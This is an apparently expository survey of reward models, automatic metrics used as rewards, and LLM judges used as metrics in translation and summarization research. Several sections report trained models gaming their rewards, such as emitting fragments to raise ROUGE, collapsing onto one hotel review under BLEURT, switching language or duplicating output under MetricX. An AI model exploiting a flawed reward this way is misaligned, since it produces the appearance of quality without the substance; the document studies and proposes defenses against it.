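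The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, with different shares of the training pairs coming from the policy itself. A sixth was a copy of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
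|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The copy of ArmoRM with smaller gaps between scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model even improved the policy more than ArmoRM did, although success was measured by ArmoRM's scores. In longer runs, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

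After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so either could explain the results. The comparison between ArmoRM and its copy is the cleanest evidence, because the two rank every output identically and differ only in the gaps between their rewards.

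High variance alone does not make a reward model good. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. This might help explain the lineage effect, if reward models from another lineage separate the policy's outputs poorly, but Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance.

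Public benchmarks usually test reward models on outputs from models other than the policy, which would have been misleading here. Of the five reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's outputs was the most accurate on other models' outputs and the least accurate on the policy's own. A developer can check for this problem with little effort by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. Measuring the variance of the scores needs no human labels, and labeling a few hundred pairs from the same sample would also show how accurate the reward model is on the policy's outputs.

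### True-or-false verdicts and ratings

A reward model can't rank two outputs if it gives them the same score. Such ties are common when a judge can only say whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Suppose two answers both meet one criterion fully and another only in part. With true-or-false verdicts and equal weights, both score 0.5. If the judge instead rates each criterion from 0 to 10, one answer might get 10 and 3 and the other 10 and 6, for overall scores of 0.65 and 0.80.

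Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings by training two small policies with two judges. With true-or-false verdicts, 26.3% to 38.0% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal rewards. Ratings reduced the share of ties in all eight settings. They also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

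This is weak evidence for ratings in general. If the formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, a format chosen in advance would win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time. The differences were also small, at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 11 of the comparisons, the two formats' results are within one standard deviation of each other when both spreads are counted, and four of the other five comparisons favor ratings.

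Fewer ties may not be the reason for the advantage either. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to give true-or-false verdicts without a written critique. The share of tied pairs rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and in 38.8% of the groups all eight answers got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Yet the policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench without critiques and 0.261 with them. Some ties are also correct, because equally good answers should get equal rewards.

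Choosing a format by accuracy, measured against the verdicts of three stronger models, would have led to the wrong choice for both judges. Ratings lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in all four settings, but usually produced better policies when used for training. They raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings, but won only three of eight training comparisons.

However, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy differently for the two formats. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 gets 90% credit if the stronger models average 8, so the two percentages are hard to compare. Training a policy with each format avoids this problem because the same grader scores both policies.

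### What reward benchmarks measure

Gehrmann offers another explanation for the weak link between benchmark scores and training results. He argues that RewardBench 2 resembles a system-level assessment because its task is to pick the highest-rated output, and that benchmarks should report segment-level results instead.

This seems to be a mistake, because RewardBench 2 compares answers to the same prompt, as WMT does at the segment level. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers, but RewardBench 2 doesn't average the scores for each model or writer, which a system-level test would do.

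PPE's system-level tests, based on the ranking of 20 chatbots, were the ones that failed to predict the quality of the trained policies, so Gehrmann is right to prefer segment-level tests. But RewardBench 2 is already a segment-level test, so its failure to predict the PPO results must have other causes. Lineage and the use of other models' outputs are more likely explanations.

Gehrmann's call for calibration tests has more merit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should prefer the higher-scored of two answers 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1. A tester could collect many such pairs and count how often people prefer the higher-scored answer. If they did so only 60% of the time, the gap should have been 0.41, so the reward model exaggerates the difference. Outside the Ties domain, RewardBench 2 would not detect this. PPE includes measures of overconfidence, but only for its comparisons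 of whole chatbots.

Standard DPO uses only which of two answers is preferred, not by how much. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, stretching all the gaps between reward scores would have produced the same training pairs. Gehrmann gives DPO as his example of an algorithm that needs calibrated scores, but his description of it as training on the difference between two reward scores isn't quite right. Calibration matters more for PPO, where the size of the reward directly affects the update.

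If a reward model exaggerates every gap between scores by the same factor, the problem is easy to fix in training. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers usually tune anyway. Uneven exaggeration is more dangerous. If a gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the other contains a factual error, but only 55% of the time when the other is merely shorter, training will push too hard for length. No choice of β can correct that, so a useful calibration test would report results separately for each kind of difference.

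Nobody has yet shown that such a test would predict training results better than accuracy does. Razin and colleagues' experiment even suggests that good calibration can conflict with fast training in short runs. ArmoRM's scores were correct by definition, yet the policy improved more slowly at first when trained on them than when trained on an imperfect substitute. Good calibration probably matters more in long runs, where the policy has time to exploit exaggerated differences between scores.

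## Using a metric as a reward

Developers can train a translation or summarization system by using an existing metric as the reward instead of building a reward model. Researchers first tried this with BLEU and ROUGE, and scores improved more reliably than the quality of the translations and summaries.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale test of BLEU as a reward. After ordinary training on human translations, Google's researchers continued with reinforcement learning, using each sentence's BLEU score as the reward. For English–French, this raised the system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people rated translations of 500 sentences, the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The researchers suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU does not match what people value.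 The second explanation is plausible, since human raters are unlikely to confirm a difference until systems differ by about 3 BLEU points. The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their tests on production data.

In summarization, readers noticed a clear loss of quality. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model on news articles in three ways. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

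| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, even with other words in between. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins with a good sentence and ends with "In. . . And. ." It scores 50 on ROUGE-1, while the more readable summary from ordinary training scores 41.58. Stray words like "in" and "and" often match something in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize broken grammar. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

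Combining the two kinds of training solved the problem. The model still learned to predict the next word in human summaries, which penalizes fragments because people rarely write them. The combined model kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and readers rated it highest. Its lead over ordinary training was only about 0.3 points, which could be chance, but the drop in readability with ROUGE alone was much too large to be chance.

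### Learned metrics and the hotel review

Gehrmann credits metrics that measure meaning with greatly reducing this kind of reward hacking. These metrics removed the incentive to scatter matching words, but some had stranger faults. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on one metric at a time. The model generated 12 candidate translations for each source sentence, and training shifted probability toward those with better scores.

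With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model learned to translate many different sentences as the same hotel review. The review roughly describes an excellent location and obliging staff, and it contains the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit". BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Two almost identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 outputs on the test set. The average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero. A model trained on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

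Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to the training data. The translation model was trained on many similar reviews, so it could easily produce one, and BLEURT's training data probably had the same bias. Ordinary tests of a metric would not reveal the fault, because no serious translation system outputs a hotel review for every sentence. BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, and COMET caused none in any of the six directions, although it lowered BLEU.

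Averaging BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, since two metrics are unlikely to overrate the same text. Mixing in ordinary training, as in summarization, also prevented it. The entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model repeats itself, was 6.58 with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with either pair of metrics. The highest possible value for 3,003 outputs is log₂ 3003 ≈ 11.55, so practically every output was different. A developer can measure entropy throughout training without human ratings.

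*Translation with Thought* reports a milder failure with COMET and CometKiwi, a related metric that needs no reference translation. When either was the only measure of quality in the reward, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. The model was also writing vague translations and copying words from the source, which is stronger evidence of a failure than the drop in BLEU, because good paraphrases lower BLEU too. Adding BLEU to the reward made both scores rise, but this is weaker evidence of better translation than it seems, because training now optimized both.

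### CometKiwi on a reward-model benchmark

Despite these failures, a small metric is appealing because it takes far less compute to run than a large language model. To test whether one can also compete on accuracy, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs of a benchmark for reward models.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, built these pairs from WMT texts that each had five translations, which people had rated from 1 to 6. They set aside the best and worst translations. The two translations in each pair come from the other three and have similar ratings, at least half a point apart. Each of the four translation directions has 100 hard pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each scorer ordered correctly.

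| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.5 | 66 | 52 | 85 | 65.1 |

Gehrmann emphasizes the translations into Chinese, where CometKiwi beat GPT-4o by 6 points. With 100 pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the two scorers' errors are independent, so the lead could easily be chance. Gemma 2 9B, which his comparison leaves out, is only one point behind CometKiwi. The only difference between CometKiwi and GPT-4o that is unlikely to be chance is GPT-4o's 18-point lead on translations from Chinese to English.

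The test supports the more modest claim that a very small metric can come close to much larger models at choosing between two translations, especially for translations into German or Chinese. Even that claim may be out of date, since CometKiwi is far behind newer LLM judges in the comparison that *Hy-MT3* reports. The test also doesn't show what a policy would learn to write if CometKiwi supplied its reward, because it only involves choosing between existing translations.

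### TranslateGemma's five rewards

Google's translation team combined several scorers instead of trusting one. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* lists five rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Uses a reference | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Overall quality, from 0 (best) to 25 | No | The whole translation |
| AutoMQM | Translation errors and their severity | No | The marked words |
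| chrF | Character sequences shared with a reference | Yes | The whole translation |
| Naturalness judge | Passages that do not sound like a native speaker | No | The marked words |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability | No | The whole output |

MetricX accepts a reference, but the team left that part of the input empty. AutoMQM is a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on professional MQM annotations to mark errors. The naturalness judge is the policy's starting model, prompted not to penalize awkward wording if the source is awkward too.

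The rewards are less independent than they appear in the list, because the references for chrF are Gemini translations that the team had selected with MetricX. A policy that moves closer to these references therefore also moves closer to the kind of translation that MetricX scores highly.

The team added the rewards together, so each reward's scale affected how much it counted. The MetricX reward was 5.0 minus the score, and the team doubled chrF to bring it roughly into line with the others. One MetricX point still counted as much as half of the whole chrF scale. Suppose translation X has a chrF score of 0.6 and a MetricX score of 3, while translation Y has 0.5 and 2. The combined reward is 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 for X and 1.0 + 3 = 4.0 for Y, so Y gets the higher reward although X has the higher chrF score.

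AutoMQM and the naturalness judge flag problems in particular words, so the algorithm handles their rewards differently. It first gives every token (a word or part of a word) the same advantage, based on the rewards for the whole translation. It then adds each token's own advantage and normalizes the sums across the batch. For example, "The fire could be stopped" might have an advantage of 0.8 as a whole, while AutoMQM marks "stopped" as a minor error, worth −1.

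| | The | fire | could | be | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole translation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| From AutoMQM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Normalized | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

The values in the last row are calculated as if these five words were the entire batch, by subtracting their mean of 0.6 and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.4. Training on the first row alone would make all five words more likely. Training on the combined signal keeps the good part of the sentence and makes the word that caused the problem less likely.

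The largest model's average MetricX score improved by 23.5%, but professional translators found a smaller improvement. Their average error score fell by 9%, from 6.43 to 5.85, across the ten language pairs they checked. The comparison is rough because the MetricX average covers 55 language pairs and different texts. But for English–German, MetricX improved from 1.63 to 1.19, while the human error score went from 2.2 to 2.3. The translators found clearer gains for languages with less training data, such as Marathi, where the error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1.

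The decline in Japanese-to-English translation came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became rarer. None of the five rewards checks names separately. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research that found COMET insensitive to names and numbers, and MetricX may have the same weakness.

It is unclear how much of the overall improvement the rewards produced. The team fine-tuned the model on translations before the reinforcement learning, and the published results show only the combined effect.

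### What MetricX overlooks

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to translate between many languages. They used GRPO with MetricX-24 as the only reward and no reference translations.

| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 |
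| MetricX and a language check | 3.96% | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 |

In one example, the model should translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX gave a Korean translation an error score of 2.36, an English paraphrase 3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented ending 2.05. All three are good scores on a scale that runs to 25. The Korean translation may well be accurate, but MetricX received only the source and the output, so it could not check whether the output was in the requested language. Its successor, MetricX-25, also receives the names of the languages, which might fix this problem.

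In a preliminary experiment, a smaller model exposed another fault in MetricX. The model learned to write its translation twice, and by the end it did so every time. MetricX reads the source, the translation and, if there is one, the reference as a single text. It apparently treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. The larger models did not learn to do this.

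The remedy gives an output a reward of −25 if a language detector finds the wrong language. Otherwise, the reward is

r = −MetricX + 20 × F1,

where F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. It combines precision, the share of the translation's words with a counterpart in the source, and recall, the share of the source's words with a counterpart in the translation. Suppose source and translation have 10 words each, and 8 of them correspond. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, which earns 16 points. If the model adds 10 invented words, precision drops to 0.4 and F1 to 0.53, which earns only 10.7. The padding costs more than 5 points, enough to outweigh most differences in MetricX between reasonable translations.

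This addition created a new loophole because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so the policy could earn points by leaving words untranslated. Liu and colleagues therefore removed passages in another language before counting the matches.

Adding only a language check to MetricX was not enough. On a multilingual version of BLEU, the model scored about 17.3 before training, 13.0 after training with MetricX and the language check, and 19.5 with the full reward, which also included word alignment. Raising the weight of the word alignment from 20 to 25 made the model worse on every measure. xCOMET, a learned metric, gave a slightly higher score to the version without word alignment. The researchers trusted BLEU more, since training on one learned metric may inflate the scores of others.

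For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, people preferred the fully trained model in 42% of cases and the original model in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These results confirm that the training helped, but they cannot settle the disagreement between BLEU and xCOMET because people did not compare the versions with and without word alignment.

TranslateGemma used the same metric, and there is no sign of a similar collapse. Its chrF reward probably helped, because Korean text shares almost no characters with a Chinese reference. Its starting point was also better. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy shows at least occasionally, and Liu and colleagues deliberately chose language pairs that their models translated poorly, where about one output in 13 was already in the wrong language.

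### A metric generated for the task

For a new task, there may be no metric to convert. Ryan and colleagues tested whether a metric generated by their AutoMetrics method could replace a reward. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handled airline customers' requests and a program could check whether it succeeded. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and fitted a metric to the results of the program's checks on those 200 runs. The metric was a weighted combination of three criteria for an LLM judge.

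An optimizer called GEPA then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the metric's score. On 25 other tasks, the success rate rose from 60% to 72%. When GEPA used the program's verdicts directly, the success rate reached 68%. The two results differ by one task out of 25, and their margins of error are 6 and 11 points, so the two rewards worked about equally well.

This is encouraging, but the metric had been fitted to the verdicts it replaced. On a task without a checking program, those verdicts would have to come from human raters and would contain more errors. GEPA also changes only the agent's instructions, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which gives the model many more ways to exploit a flawed metric. Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric fitted to so few tasks can pick up quirks of the data, and recommend that an expert check the criteria.

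### Before the training starts

A simple program could have caught the bad outputs in most of the failures in translation. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a Chinese-to-English example scored with COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58, and an English translation with five invented rules added scored 5.60.

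He et al. generated eight candidates for each sentence and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. For one model on Ukrainian, Czech and English, the average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. They then rejected every candidate that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length relative to the source. With these two rules, COMET rose to 79.3 and BLEURT to 65.9.

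A developer who wants to convert a metric into a reward can work through these points:

- The metric should work without references, or with references that a stronger model can write cheaply. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, found COMET and COMET-QE more suitable for training than BLEU, and the reference-free COMET-QE worked surprisingly well. They judged the results with automatic metrics, so readers might have seen less benefit.
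- A higher reward must mean a better output. With MetricX, forgetting to reverse the sign would train the policy to make as many errors as possible. If the reward is a sum, the developer should also check how much each part varies among outputs for the same prompt, because the part that varies most has the most influence.
- The metric has to be fast. With 20,000 prompts and 8 outputs each, one pass through the data requires 160,000 scores. Scoring them one at a time takes about 27 minutes at a hundredth of a second each and about 44 hours at one second each.
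- A language detector should check every translation. Detectors are unreliable for some rare languages, so the developer should first test the detector on correct translations, or training will punish good work.
- The length of the output should stay within a plausible range compared with the source. The lower limit catches empty outputs, and the upper limit catches padding and endless repetition. *PEGRL* (2026), which combines CometKiwi with chrF or BLEU in its reward, also includes a penalty for excessively long outputs.

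The right size for the penalty depends on the training method. He et al. used minus infinity, which works when training keeps only the best candidate. In GRPO, it would make the group's average infinite. Even a finite penalty can shrink the differences between the other outputs. If seven outputs earn about 11 points and an eighth gets −25, the standard deviation is about 12, so a difference of 2 points between two good translations becomes 0.17 after normalization. This matters little if violations are rare, but a policy that often writes in the wrong language will learn little else until it stops doing so.

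## Using a reward model or LLM judge as a metric

Researchers also report a reward model's scores or an LLM judge's verdicts as measurements of quality. A scorer built to choose among answers only has to rank the answers to one prompt correctly, but a published result combines scores across hundreds of prompts and often compares systems that write in different styles.

An average reward of 3.2 means little by itself because Bradley–Terry training does not fix the zero point of the reward scale. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore compares average rewards only between models scored by the same reward model. This avoids the zero-point problem, but the average can still be misleading.

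### Averages and win rates

Here a reward model scores two systems on three prompts.

| | System X | System Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| News summary | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Python function | −3.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Average | −0.33 | 1.5 | −1.83 |

X wins two of the three comparisons, but Y has a much higher average because rewards for code vary so widely that the third prompt outweighs the other two. A win rate counts every prompt equally, so X leads with 67%. Which result is fairer depends on why the gap on the third prompt is so large. The average is fairer if X's function deletes the user's files, but the win rate is fairer if the function merely lacks comments.

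A compromise is to turn each gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and average the results. X's probabilities of winning are 0.55, 0.57 and 0.002, which average 38%. Y is still ahead, but no single prompt can set X back by more than one win. This works only if the gaps match people's real preferences.

*AdaBoN* (2025) reports both kinds of result for a method that divides a fixed number of generated answers unevenly among prompts to maximize the total reward. Its median win rate per prompt against an equal division was only 51–52%. The paper includes this figure to check that no prompt does too badly, but a win rate is poorly suited to that because it counts small and large losses the same.

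Win rates should come from comparisons on the same prompt. The experiments with small agents instead used a formula based on the average and standard deviation of each model's rewards. If a trained model scores exactly 0.5 higher than the original on every prompt, it wins every comparison. But if each model's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 because some prompts earn more than others, the formula treats those differences between prompts as noise and gives a win rate of only 64%.

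In practice, a reward model's average score for a prompt contains some information about quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used scorers to select the best part of a pool of responses to many prompts. For all six open reward models and both commercial judges tested, subtracting each prompt's estimated average from the scores kept the order within prompts the same but led to selected responses with lower helpfulness ratings. Accuracy within prompts was a poor guide to how well a model selected responses, since the most accurate model on that measure selected worse ones than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

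### Prompted models and a trained metric

Even with a clear scale, a general scorer may be less accurate than a specialized metric. Gehrmann tested this on SEAHORSE, which contains over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. He gave LLMs the annotators' instructions and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the article supported the summary. He used 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples because the data for one source were unavailable.

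| Scorer | Correlation with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mT5, fine-tuned on SEAHORSE | 0.59 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 70.1% |
| mT5, fine-tuned on XNLI | 0.43 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 72.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | |

The best scorer was mT5, an older language model that SEAHORSE's developers fine-tuned on their own ratings. That training data is probably its main advantage, because the same model fine-tuned on XNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, did worse than all but one of the LLMs. A team with thousands of ratings for its own task should therefore consider training a metric, while a team without them will probably do better with a prompted LLM.

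The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the LLMs had to answer yes or no, whereas a trained classifier can usually output a probability, which tends to correlate better. If the fine-tuned model's scores were normally distributed, rounding them to yes or no at the midpoint would lower its correlation from 0.59 to about 0.47, the same as GPT-5's. The best LLM also agreed with the human label about as often as two human raters agree with each other (73% of the time), so some of the trained metric's lead may come from learning these particular raters' habits.

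GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time. Given their accuracies, both must have disagreed with the human label on about 22% of the summaries. If their errors were independent, that figure would have been 8%. Averaging the two models would have helped little, whether these disagreements reflect errors the models share or faulty labels.

LLM judges have won other comparisons. *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) lists results for SummEval, another set of rated summaries. G-Eval, a GPT-4 judge, had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.36 for UniEval, an evaluator based on a smaller language model, and 0.13 for BERTScore. Gehrmann cites recent studies on both sides and considers the question open for attribution. The LLMs in his test date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 WMT results suggest that newer judges can beat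 metrics trained on ratings for the same task.

Developers can also combine scorers. Winata and colleagues' method, MetaMetrics, rescales each scorer's output to between 0 and 1 and computes a weighted sum. It searches for the weights that make the sum correlate most with human ratings. A second version uses decision trees and drops the least useful scorers one at a time. For translation, the researchers fitted the combination to WMT ratings from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023 and 2024. A reward model they built this way ranked fifth of 155 on the original RewardBench in November 2024.

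Gehrmann points out that MetaMetrics did well on both kinds of benchmark, but with a different model for each. The same method works for metrics and reward models, but the weights have to be refitted. Fitting matters because a plain average of existing metrics reached a correlation of only 0.15 on SummEval, far below G-Eval alone.

### Good rankings from weak individual scores

In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges to rate answers to open questions in 10 languages, using the same instructions and 1-to-7 scale as human raters. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 each ranked 95% of system pairs in the same order as people did. On pairs of individual answers, counting ties, they agreed with people only 56% and 57% of the time. For summaries of reviews, the best agreement was 91% on pairs of systems and 51% on pairs of individual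 summaries.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Eight of the 16 systems had average human ratings between 5.87 and 5.97, while the weakest had 4.27. A judge that guessed the order of those eight and got every other pair right would score about 88%. GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from four to nine of the systems. Such a judge can tell good systems from bad ones, but a small lead near the top of its ranking is very weak evidence that one system is better than another. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' accurate rankings may partly reflect irrelevant properties of the text.

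### Length and formatting

A judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers favors the same systems on every prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, lists and bold type. Other pairs contained a short answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one.

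| Judge | Bias toward markdown | Bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

If a tie counts as half a win, a bias of 0.76 means that a system could beat an otherwise identical one 88% of the time by adding markdown. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, whereas four of the automated judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. The difference is large, although the human sample is tiny.

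Style affects people's votes too. In Scale AI's ranking of chatbots by user preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first, but it drops to 12th when the ranking is adjusted for style.

Reward models can also favor style over correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat received a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47, and a longer version with the same error received 4.66. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, a leading reward model of the time scored the correct answer higher in only 46.6% of cases. Ranking systems by that model's average reward could easily have put a wordy, inaccurate system above a concise, accurate one.

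Evidence conflicts on how much judges now favor longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert labels. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that Llama favored longer answers by 9.9 points more than people did, and GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points more. The two judges with the smallest biases favored longer answers by about 2 points less than people did.

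The near-zero correlations are hard to believe. Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat. With 2,391 pairs, chance could also easily move a correlation by 0.02. Perhaps the effect canceled out when the researchers combined the two orders of each pair. *PRIMEAPE* compares judges with people, which is more informative because it separates a judge's excess preference for length from the preference that people also have.

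### Length-controlled win rates

Statistical adjustment can remove part of a length bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, an LLM judge estimates the probability that the system's answer beats a fixed baseline's. The researchers then fit a formula to these probabilities:

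P(win) = logistic(a + b tanh(d/s) + c(x)).

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a represents the system's general strength against the baseline, and c(x) adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and b measures how much length helps this system. Because tanh levels off, the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the formula over the prompts with the middle term set to zero.

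If a system has a = −0.2, b = 1 and c(x) = 0, and all its answers are longer by one standard deviation, its raw win rate is logistic(−0.2 + 0.76) ≈ 64%. Without the length term, its win rate is 45%, so it would lose most comparisons instead of winning most.

The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 and made the results harder to manipulate. When the baseline, a GPT-4 model, was compared with its own standard answers, its raw win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Length control narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The effect was much smaller for some other models. For an older GPT-4, the gap shrank only from 13.8 points (9.4% to 23.2%) to 12.2 points (21.6% to 33.8%). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar test, in which one model's length-controlled win rate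 still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. Some of this variation may be justified, since a more detailed answer can be more useful.

The formula assumes that any advantage associated with length is undesirable. If a system's longer answers win because they contain more relevant facts, the adjustment unfairly lowers its score. The formula also assumes that each system writes some answers shorter than the baseline's and some longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check this. If all of a system's answers are twice as long as the baseline's, there are no data on how it would do at equal length, so the adjusted figure is an extrapolation.

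A developer could even exploit the adjustment by truncating answers that would lose anyway. The formula would then attribute those losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing large values of b. Their formula also doesn't correct for a preference for markdown, except where markdown correlates with length.

### The order of the answers

Many LLM judges favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins, with each pair shown in both orders. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen gave almost the same verdicts each time, so repeating the test would not have exposed its bias.

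The direction and size of the bias also depend on the task. In *PRIMEAPE*'s English comparisons, the judges on average chose the first answer in both orders 18.9% of the time and the second in both orders 2.2% of the time. Norman and colleagues found a bias of 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Haiku gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of SummEval summaries, choosing the second summary both times in 794 pairs and the first both times in one.

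Ratings of single answers can also depend on the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing that order produced a different top-rated answer for 15–41% of prompts.

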